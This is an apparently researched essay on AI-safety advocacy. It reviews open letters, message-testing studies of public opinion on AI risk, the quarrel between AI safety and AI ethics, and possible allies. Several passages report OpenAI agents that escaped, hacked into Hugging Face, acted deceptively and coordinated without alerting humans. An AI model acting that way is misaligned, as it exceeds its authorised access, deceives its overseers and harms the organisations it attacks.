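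The usual objection to these statements is that signing is easy and commits no one to anything, and some signers' later actions support it. Musk signed the call for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The three chief executives who called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority kept building more powerful models, and the sentence they signed didn't require them to stop. Critics could reasonably suspect that the executives were also advertising their products by warning how powerful those products were.

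Signing can be risky for employees. Of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by launch day, 267 did so anonymously, presumably because some of them expected trouble at work or in public. Signing anonymously avoids that trouble, but outsiders learn less from an anonymous signature because they can't ask the signer to stand by it.

Two readers who commented on Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether such letters influence governments. One, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found them very useful because officials know they can't judge the technical questions themselves, and a public signal from credible people gives them cover to act. The other thought that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023 and could threaten to leave a company that needed them. Those employees have no similar leverage over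 Washington, and the reader recalled that physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little political influence, although physicists had built the bomb.

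## What experiments say about messages and messengers

Soares and Mowshowitz could only guess how many signers a blunter letter would have lost. Researchers can study such questions by showing different texts to different people and comparing their answers, and several groups have done this with warnings about AI. Campaigners often cite the results as evidence of things the experiments didn't measure. A message that frightens people, for example, may not win their support for a law or persuade them to act.

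### How a message test works

In a randomized message test, a computer randomly assigns each participant to read one of several texts or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. With large enough groups, random assignment balances out differences in age, politics and earlier opinions, so any clear difference in the answers probably comes from the texts. If 60% of the people who read a warning support a law and 55% of the control group do, the warning raised support by about five percentage points.

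Without a control group, the researcher would see only the 60% and might attribute all of it to the warning. Some researchers instead question the same people before and after they read a message. This shows whether their answers change, but participants may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, or answer differently because they have had more time to think.

A study also has to measure the outcome its conclusion is about. A researcher can measure concern about AI, support for a policy, or action such as signing a petition, and a text may affect each differently.

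### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

Critics in AI ethics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

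One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening passage, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different content but not different styles. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings.

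| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31* |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14* |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

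The starred effects could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% standard, we should expect three or four to look true by luck. They therefore also applied a stricter standard, which the starred effects did not meet.

The headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. The one result suggesting they did, the drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not reappear in the larger June sample. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

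This is good evidence that a few alarming stories do not displace people's other worries. But the critics' complaint is partly about institutions, and a government could spend less on studying bias even if voters cared about it as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

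### What raises concern

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer and more frightening material. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and questioned them before and after. The readers then viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. Their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not, a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the shift.

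The readers also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe, and the data were about 37 times more likely if their views had really shifted than if they hadn't. This should matter to AI-safety advocates, who often ask for mandatory testing, because a reader who concludes that tests don't work has less reason to support a law requiring them. The result was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

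In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues randomly assigned another 718 people to read descriptions of AI systems that either used human terms, such as "how they think", or avoided them. The wording made almost no difference to readers' opinions, so campaigners probably have more to gain from choosing the right subject than from adjusting such wording. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government program funded the work.

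Kestin and Soares, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience at a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. They matched the answers of 89 people who responded both before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from broad ranges such as 40–60%, so the median's rise from about 50% to about 70% was a move of only one range.

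Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers may be the easiest to persuade, but both groups were very small and the audience had chosen to attend. The average attendee was already far more worried than the AI researchers in a 2023 survey, whose median estimate was 5%. The study had no control group, and Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

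The largest figures come from the weakest method, asking people whether a text changed their minds, which encourages them to say yes. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also used short texts, in their case headlines, but they compared readers with a control group and found a change of a fraction of a point.

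### What raises support for a policy

The most frightening message does not always win the most support. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful and hopeful appeals about existential risk from AI. The fearful appeal raised people's sense of danger the most, but the hopeful one increased support for AI regulation the most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

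These results fit the loss of confidence among the "Doomsday" readers. People need to believe in a remedy before they support it, and a warning that makes the problem seem unmanageable can weaken that belief. Such warnings may do less to reduce support for a pause, because people can support one without trusting anyone to build AI safely.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, a late-2024 survey about AI and jobs with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI.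 The balanced statement combined the two. The Italian province of Bolzano supported the work, and the ROCKWOOL foundation in Berlin paid one researcher's salary.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the statements differed much less in their effects on which policies people chose. All three slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. So a message about lost jobs can persuade people that the government should act without giving them a clear idea of what it should do.

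Supporters of AI can also change opinions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative messages about AI's environmental effects on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

The wording of the survey question may matter more than any of these messages. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that often polls on AI. Most of the policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing, a gap almost three times as large as the effect of the pessimistic statement about jobs. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, but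 that question named a particular policy as well as a reason for it, and voters may have objected to either the testing or the national-security rationale.

People may support a policy without worrying about catastrophe. The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round people supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophic risks. The proposals included government tests, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch". Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would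 obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

Focus groups can reveal why people react as they do, but they are small and their members influence each other. These focus groups had no control group, and Engagious did not name a client.

### What moves people to act

During the survey, Battiston and colleagues also asked participants whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. At the end, participants could follow a link to sign it. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

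The balanced statement raised demand for government intervention by four points. But people who read the balanced or optimistic statement were about three points less likely than the control group to say they would sign a petition. The same text can therefore increase support for government action while making people less willing to help bring it about. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians have reason to hesitate before campaigning on AI.

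That conclusion depends mainly on what people said they would do. Three percent of the sample signed, which is only about 80 to 100 people in each group, so the experiment could not distinguish a statement's effect from chance unless it changed the signing rate by almost a third. The statements were also about the economy, and a warning about extinction or children might have had a different effect.

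Campaigners most often cite a test that compared such themes directly. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The work came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling.

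Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came second, and their scores varied least with wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

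This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them compelling. But one theme has to come last, however persuasive it is. Suppose messages about jobs would lead 6 people in 100 to write to Congress. Messages about extinction could finish last whether they would lead 5 in 100 to write or none. A campaign could find out which only by using a control group and counting letters.

People were also predicting their own behavior, and the Change.org results show how unreliable such predictions can be. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore need a second message that explains what the government could do.

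Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk ranked poorly because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Their test took place nine months before the public learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the ranking may be out of date.

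*Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* describes studies by the research organization Rethink Priorities of how the public reacts to terms used in effective altruism. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, was consistently less popular than the other terms. People liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well, and they generally preferred specific causes such as AI safety to broad concepts. But people can like a cause without being moved to act for it, so a group worried about extinction may have a reasonably attractive name and still find that the risk of extinction does little to persuade people to write to a senator.

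### What a single session leaves out

Most of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the message, so they don't know whether the effect lasted a week, let alone until an election. Small effects may fade. They may also accumulate as people encounter the same idea repeatedly, a possibility Hou and colleagues raise about their own weak results.

Participants in experiments also read with unusual care. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly, which removed 85 of 900 responses. A campaign's audience has no such incentive and may stop reading before the end of the first sentence.

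In real campaigns, people also hear from the other side. Kestin raised counterarguments during Soares's talk, and the AI Policy Institute included objections in its questions, but neither compared people who heard the objections with people who did not. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI and found that participants rejected many of its claims about health, food and the economy. That is encouraging for advocates of regulation, though the industry could produce a more persuasive script. A fuller experiment would randomly show people the warning, the reply, both or neither, and question them again a month later.

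### Who delivers the warning

In its first round, Engagious told participants that three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though the three men know the technology and have a financial interest in defending it.

For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped model, which had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

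The comparison suggests that a real event persuades more people than a famous person's opinion does. But the firm made other changes to the script at the same time, any of which might have helped. It acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to a randomized test of party figures. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly opposed preemption. Each respondent heard that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions on AI, then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting laws that would make AI companies liable for harm to children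 helped candidates of both parties, among both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt candidates, although Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral about it.

Toscano and Stone advised readers to treat such reports of vote-switching with some skepticism. Their experiment also shows how voters judge a candidate with a given position, not whether a Republican can persuade other Republicans that AI is dangerous.

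They also asked people whether they agreed with five statements by public figures, without saying who had made them:

| Source of the statement | Subject | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man" | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
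| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Nobody knew that the words were the pope's, and few people would object to moral discernment, so this doesn't prove that he is a good messenger on AI. A test of the pope himself would show everyone the same sentence and vary only the name attached to it. None of these studies did that for clergy, scientists or parents.

The case for using such messengers therefore comes mostly from other fields. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research, beginning in the 1940s, which found that conversations with respected members of a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. Climate campaigners have applied a similar idea by training people whom particular audiences already trust. This may work for AI, but a pastor who talks about superintelligence isn't speaking from professional knowledge, as a doctor is when talking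 about the health effects of heat. A congregation might trust the pastor's motives but doubt the pastor's grasp of the subject.

### A shared body for testing messages

A communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work has proposed that the AI field create an equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies what different parts of the public value, which arguments persuade them and whom they trust. Its flagship project, Britain Talks Climate, began with a survey of 10,385 people and sorts the British public into seven groups by their values. The charity provides the results and training for free, and it stays nonpartisan so that organizations wary of campaigners can use its work, as local councils and the UN's climate panel have.

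The proposed body would ask the same seven groups about AI, test messages on each, and identify whom each group trusts. To save money, it would draw on an existing survey of 3,513 British residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. It would then train clinicians, scientists, religious leaders and other professionals to talk to people who are not looking for information about AI. The proposer found organizations that did parts of this work but none that did all of it.

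The proposal's author acknowledged being new to AI safety and not yet having asked the survey's owners to cooperate, and expected opinion to shift by single or low double digits at best. One early reader asked whether a lack of public engagement was what held AI safety back, and suggested starting with policy audiences and professional groups.

Each group now picks its own texts and questions, so nobody can tell whether a message about children works better than a hopeful message about regulation. Many of the testers also want a particular answer. A shared organization with no campaign of its own could measure the same outcomes each time, include control groups, contact people again months later and publish the results for messages that fail.

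Neutrality would be harder to achieve than in the climate case, because groups working on present harms might distrust a toolkit paid for by the AI-safety community's few large funders. If the toolkit is free to everyone, AI companies can use it too.

### Whether tested words mislead people

Message tests measure how persuasive a claim is, and a false claim may be very persuasive. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes experiments on more than a thousand short videos, which the firm judged by how much they raised support for Democrats. Populist messages about AI did better than messages on other topics. The report's printed example begins by claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, and then promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing.

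*Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that no credible research supports the 75% figure and accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation". Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology. Blue Rose did not report how much of the video's effect came from the figure and how much from the promises, so the false number may not have caused the effect. But a method that scores messages only by their effect on votes gives the writer no reason to remove it.

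ITIF was also selective. It complained that Blue Rose Research had buried its most balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. But ITIF did not mention a question reported on the same page about AI's long-term impact on society, to which 18% gave an optimistic answer and 39% a pessimistic one.

A harder case is a message that is entirely true but omits the speaker's main reason. Suppose an advocate fears extinction above all, but talks only about children because a test showed that messages about children do better. People who respond may believe they have joined a child-safety campaign. Soares objects to this kind of retreat from the main point.

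Advocates of tested messages can answer that choosing what to emphasize is normal in politics. A campaigner who sincerely wants to protect children from chatbots isn't lying by mentioning that goal first, and parents get a protection they want. Trippenbach and colleagues also say openly that they want concern about jobs and children to produce rules, such as independent audits and tests before release, that would reduce catastrophic risks too. However, few people who see an advertisement about chatbots will read that paper.

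Campaigners can avoid much of this problem by testing ways to explain their real reason rather than substitutes for it. In the script that Engagious recommends, the speaker begins with jobs, data centers and children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, then says plainly that AI might threaten humanity, and finally asks for specific rules. Listeners know what the campaigners fear before deciding whether to support them. If a message works only when it omits that fear, opponents can undo its effect by telling people what was left out.

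## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, and attempts to settle it

AI-ethics researchers have more reason than most people to distrust a campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs or children. They study present harms, and many of them think the AI-safety community has made those harms harder to fix. But they also want governments to control AI companies, so they look like natural allies.

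The dispute predates ChatGPT. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes a 2016 article in which the researcher Kate Crawford called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in AI systems. By 2022, according to Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, the two camps sometimes strongly disliked each other. People in AI ethics thought the AI safety camp was obsessed with problems that might never arise. Many AI safety researchers dismissed much of the ethics work at top AI labs as public relations that did not change the technology's direction.

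The dispute was also personal. In 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team after drawing attention to present harms. When CNN later asked Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, why he had not spoken up for her, he said her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as AI taking over. The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023) criticized that remark, although it came from research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement.

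### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 brought the quarrel to a wider public. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". That 2021 paper, by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, compared language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them. Three days after the letter appeared, the four replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

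They objected that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. They accused companies of exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, spreading synthetic media that reinforces oppression, and concentrating power among a few people. They blamed longtermism for the neglect of these harms. They also opposed describing AI as a mind, because people then trust its output too readily and blame the machine for decisions its builders made.

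This criticism was partly unfair, because the letter did warn of propaganda and lost jobs, and its proposed rules included audits and liability for harm caused by AI. But the pause itself would have left every existing system in use.

The four critics also objected to a footnote in which the Future of Life Institute listed eugenics, along with human cloning, among potentially catastrophic technologies that society had halted. They pointed out that eugenics had done real harm, not just potential harm.

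The critics wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose the data and designs behind their models, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make the big decisions, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies copy, and workers traumatized by filtering AI's output.

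### What the two sides disagree about

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected the complaints each side makes about the other. One complaint from AI ethics is that talk of extinction draws money, students and regulators away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested readers' worries, not budgets, so their experiments don't show whether this happens. The complaint about money is especially hard to judge because a donor who came to AI through effective altruism might otherwise have paid for malaria nets rather than research on biased hiring software.

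Another complaint is that warnings of extinction help AI companies. The warnings make their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and let executives call for rules on future systems while resisting rules on current ones. Fellows at the Center for AI Safety made a similar point in The Boston Globe, writing that companies said they wanted regulation but had opposed limits on training data and remedies for people whose data they had taken. These criticisms could be true even if the executives' fears are sincere.

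AI-ethics researchers also complain that the AI-safety community consists mostly of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. Such people are less likely to have an experience like that of Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta, who spent nearly a week in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly linked him to thefts in a state he had never visited. Some critics also say that the community's ideas descend from eugenics. AI-safety researchers call this an attack on their integrity that doesn't answer their arguments. The community's makeup is a good reason to question its priorities, but it is little evidence of whether AI could escape human control.

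The AI-safety side usually answers by pointing to the size of the stakes. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, even without counting future generations. Baum noticed an irony in this reasoning. People oppose racial bias because they think everyone's life counts equally, but the same belief leads some longtermists to neglect racial bias, because they give equal weight to the much larger number of people who may live in the future.

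But the answer depends on the 1% figure. Bristow and colleagues see the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements, since people in AI ethics generally think it is negligible for the foreseeable future. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll falls from 80 million deaths to 8. The two sides also have different values. AI-safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, while AI-ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off. New evidence about AI could narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but not the one about values.

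In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticized the pause letter. NPR reported that the agents had acted together without alerting humans. The incident makes it harder to call AI that acts without its operators' permission imaginary, though hacking a company is far from ending humanity. It also fits the critics' point about responsibility, because a company chose to build and run those agents.

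AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, rejecting the assumption that they must be either true or insincere. But it agrees with the AI-safety community that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019 an international report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for $1 to $2 per person per year, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations they received. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can therefore support defenses against a pandemic that AI helps to cause.

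### Proposals for a truce

Academics were proposing ways to end the dispute years before the pause letter. Baum distinguished researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest from those who want it to benefit society, and put both people worried about present harms and people worried about future harms in the second group. He suggested they could make concern for society normal among AI researchers, work on technical problems that affect both current and future systems, and build AI expertise in government.

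This would require both sides to stop arguing about which harms matter most. People worried about the distant future would also have to accept less attention to their concerns, because Baum advised leading with present harms, which interest researchers and officials more. He hoped that some of the people this attracted would later care about future generations, and AI-ethics researchers might reasonably see that as recruitment. A bigger problem is that his distinction no longer separates allies from opponents, because the leading AI companies also say they work for humanity's benefit.

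*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the divide a mistake and asked only that each camp take the other's work seriously. The long-term camp would have to accept that policies and research on today's problems could shape later outcomes, and the short-term camp would have to accept that forecasting and contingency planning could help it. Neither camp would need to change its goals. But the proposal offered the long-term camp more, since a researcher who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy has little use for forecasts of it.

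Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted researchers to stop relying on those two labels. They replaced them with four questions, each with a range of possible answers:

- How advanced are the AI systems in question?
- How far in the future are their effects?
- How certain are those effects?
- How extreme are they?

A biased algorithm in use today, for example, might make inequality permanent. Researchers could overlook this long-term effect of a current system if they sorted everything into two camps. The labels also cause misunderstandings. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

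Under this proposal, each side gives up a convenient label and has to explain its assumptions. A researcher who studies extinction would say that the work is speculative, and one who studies bias would say whether they doubt that advanced AI is coming or give priority to people alive today. This would clear up confusion but would not end the quarrel, because none of the four questions is about who makes the decisions or who pays for the research. Stix and Maas tried to avoid the underlying dispute by seeking agreement on particular policies.

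### Company power as a common cause

Soon after the release of GPT-4, a writer whose field was solar geoengineering made a more political proposal. The writer argued that both kinds of harm come from the same handful of companies, which make decisions affecting everyone and do so without any oversight. On this view, the companies are imposing a faulty product on the public if AI is a stochastic parrot, and risking everyone's life if it is close to superintelligence. Both camps should therefore want to slow the companies down, deflate the hype and put them under public scrutiny.

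This proposal would require the most from both sides. AI-safety researchers would have to treat companies that employ many of their friends as opponents, and stop relying on private advice and sympathetic insiders. AI-ethics researchers would have to work with people whose ideas some of them consider corrupt, and accept that fear of extinction can be useful against the industry. The writer thought a coalition could succeed because much smaller coalitions had held back geoengineering for at least a decade.

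If the two kinds of harm really have the same source, the same measures should reduce both. The table considers six common proposals.

| Measure | Effect on catastrophic risk | Effect on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can find dangerous abilities before release | Can find discrimination and privacy violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report hidden test results | Staff can report misuse of data or mistreatment of workers |
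| Liability | Discourages smaller accidents, but no company could pay for a global disaster | Compensates victims and makes harm expensive |
| Licensing | A regulator can refuse a dangerous model | Helps if it covers ordinary uses such as hiring, but may shut out small competitors |
| Limits on training | Delay models that nobody may be able to control | Leave existing systems in use |
| Disclosure of training data | Helps a little, by showing whether a model learned from dangerous material | Shows artists and others whether a company used their work |

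Audits and whistleblower protection serve both aims best, as long as the law covers both kinds of harm. An audit that checks only whether a model can help make weapons will not reveal whether it discriminates against job applicants. Liability and data disclosure mainly help people AI is harming now, while limits on training mainly address catastrophe. Licensing could serve both aims, but it could also protect the largest companies from competition and so increase the concentration of power it was supposed to reduce.

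The argument from power is weakest on models that anyone can download and modify. People who fear control by a few companies have reason to welcome such models, while people who fear homemade biological weapons have reason to restrict them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how much centralized control is justified as the central disagreement in this area. Breaking OpenAI into five companies would spread power more widely but might speed up the AI race. People with a shared opponent can agree more easily on what to block, as in the fight over state AI laws, than on what should replace it.

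### The case against a shared banner

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, urged people who care about present harms not to join a broad campaign for safety. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, was responding to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris extended "AI safety" to everything from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. President Biden's executive order that week also covered both kinds of threat, with protections in housing, work and education alongside technical rules for the most advanced models.

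Chen admitted that this was smart politics but objected that "safety" changes which solutions people consider. He argued that officials write standards and reporting requirements without asking whether companies should be able to collect endless data or weaken workers' power, the practices that make AI profitable.

He supported this with a historical comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. To protect Black Americans from white mobs, President Truman's administration called for a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made "lawful" violence by the state seem legitimate. The goal changed from ending violence to modernizing the police, and reformers could argue only about whether the authorities followed fair procedures. The policies helped make mass imprisonment possible, although the people who wrote them had wanted racial equality.

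Chen feared that AI activists would end up in the same position, able to demand audits and risk assessments but not to challenge the business itself. An auditor might find that software tracking warehouse workers' every movement is accurate, secure and equally strict with workers of every race, and certify it as safe. The workers would still have had no say in whether their employer should watch them. Chen's objection therefore applies even to audits, the measure the two camps agree on most easily.

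Later laws in California, New York and Europe rely heavily on published paperwork, which gives Chen some support. The comparison with policing shows that procedural reform can strengthen what it was meant to restrain, but one case can't show that it usually does. An audit can also produce evidence that activists use to demand more. Chen had good reason to doubt that these allies would help, but he did not explain how the opponents of data collection would win a majority without allies. Groups could still cooperate on a whistleblower bill without sharing Chen's goals or calling themselves a movement for AI safety.

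### Whether the two fields have moved closer

Recent studies of published research show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately, but with less hostility than the public quarrel suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

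They concluded that the fields depend on a few people to connect them, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from the few prolific authors that such networks usually have, not from the divide. The distances between authors are better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

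Individual authors are also less divided than the headline figure implies. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary, and 51% of the repeat authors had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also left out papers that appeared only online, where AI-safety researchers publish much of their work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (who is affiliated with Google DeepMind) looked instead at what researchers in each field wrote about the other. They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025 and had an AI model score each one on how seriously it discussed the other field's views and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They checked some of the scores themselves.

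| How the paper treats the other field | AI-ethics papers | AI-safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its approach | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Places both sets of concerns side by side | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Discusses its views and connects the two | 1.19% | 2.14% |

The remaining 95.4% of the papers did none of these things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't measure intent. Someone who writes about a technical flaw in image recognition may have no reason to discuss extinction or racism. Open rejection was rare, appearing in only 32 papers, though AI-ethics researchers were more than four times as likely to write one.

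The same study found that both fields work on auditing, transparency and the weakness of regulation, and that both doubt whether standard AI tests measure what they are meant to. The two fields often approach these subjects differently. On regulation, for example, AI-ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable for harm, while AI-safety researchers ask whether a system is reliable.

Neither study measured whether collaboration was increasing, so the best evidence that the two fields are moving closer comes from their institutions. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds an annual conference for both fields, though Roytburg and Miller noted that its call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) recruited most of its 93 survey respondents through that conference. Even in this group, technical researchers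 collaborated across disciplines less than others did and placed less value on research with human subjects. The gap is probably wider among people who would not attend a joint conference.

Outside research, the two camps have cooperated most easily on specific requests. Bristow and colleagues cite open letters calling for general-purpose AI to be included in the European Union's AI Act, for restrictions on nonconsensual deepfakes, and for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. Some AI-ethics figures have since signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has support from well beyond either field.

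## Unions, parents, churches, conservatives and data-center opponents as partners

Many of the best-known organizations that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration do not work mainly on AI. They represent teachers, actors, bereaved parents and evangelical Christians, and they came to the subject with their own complaints. The table covers five kinds of partner, and its last column lists which of their demands would also reduce catastrophic risk.

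| Partner and leading organizations | Main complaint | What it asks for | What it brings | Overlap with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions (AFL-CIO, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA) | Employers use AI to replace and monitor workers | Bargaining rights, limits on AI at work, copyright protection | Members, paid organizers, ties to Democrats | Transparency; a say for workers in AI research |
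| Parents (Parents RISE!, ParentsTogether, Blessed Mother Family Foundation) | Chatbots manipulate children, sometimes with fatal results | Safety tests before release, liability, online protections for children | Moral authority with both parties | Tests before release; liability |
| Churches (Catholic Church, National Association of Evangelicals, Congress of Christian Leaders) | Machines imitate people and displace human relationships | Respect for human dignity, human control, honesty about what is a machine | Moral authority, congregations | Human control of weapons and other powerful systems |
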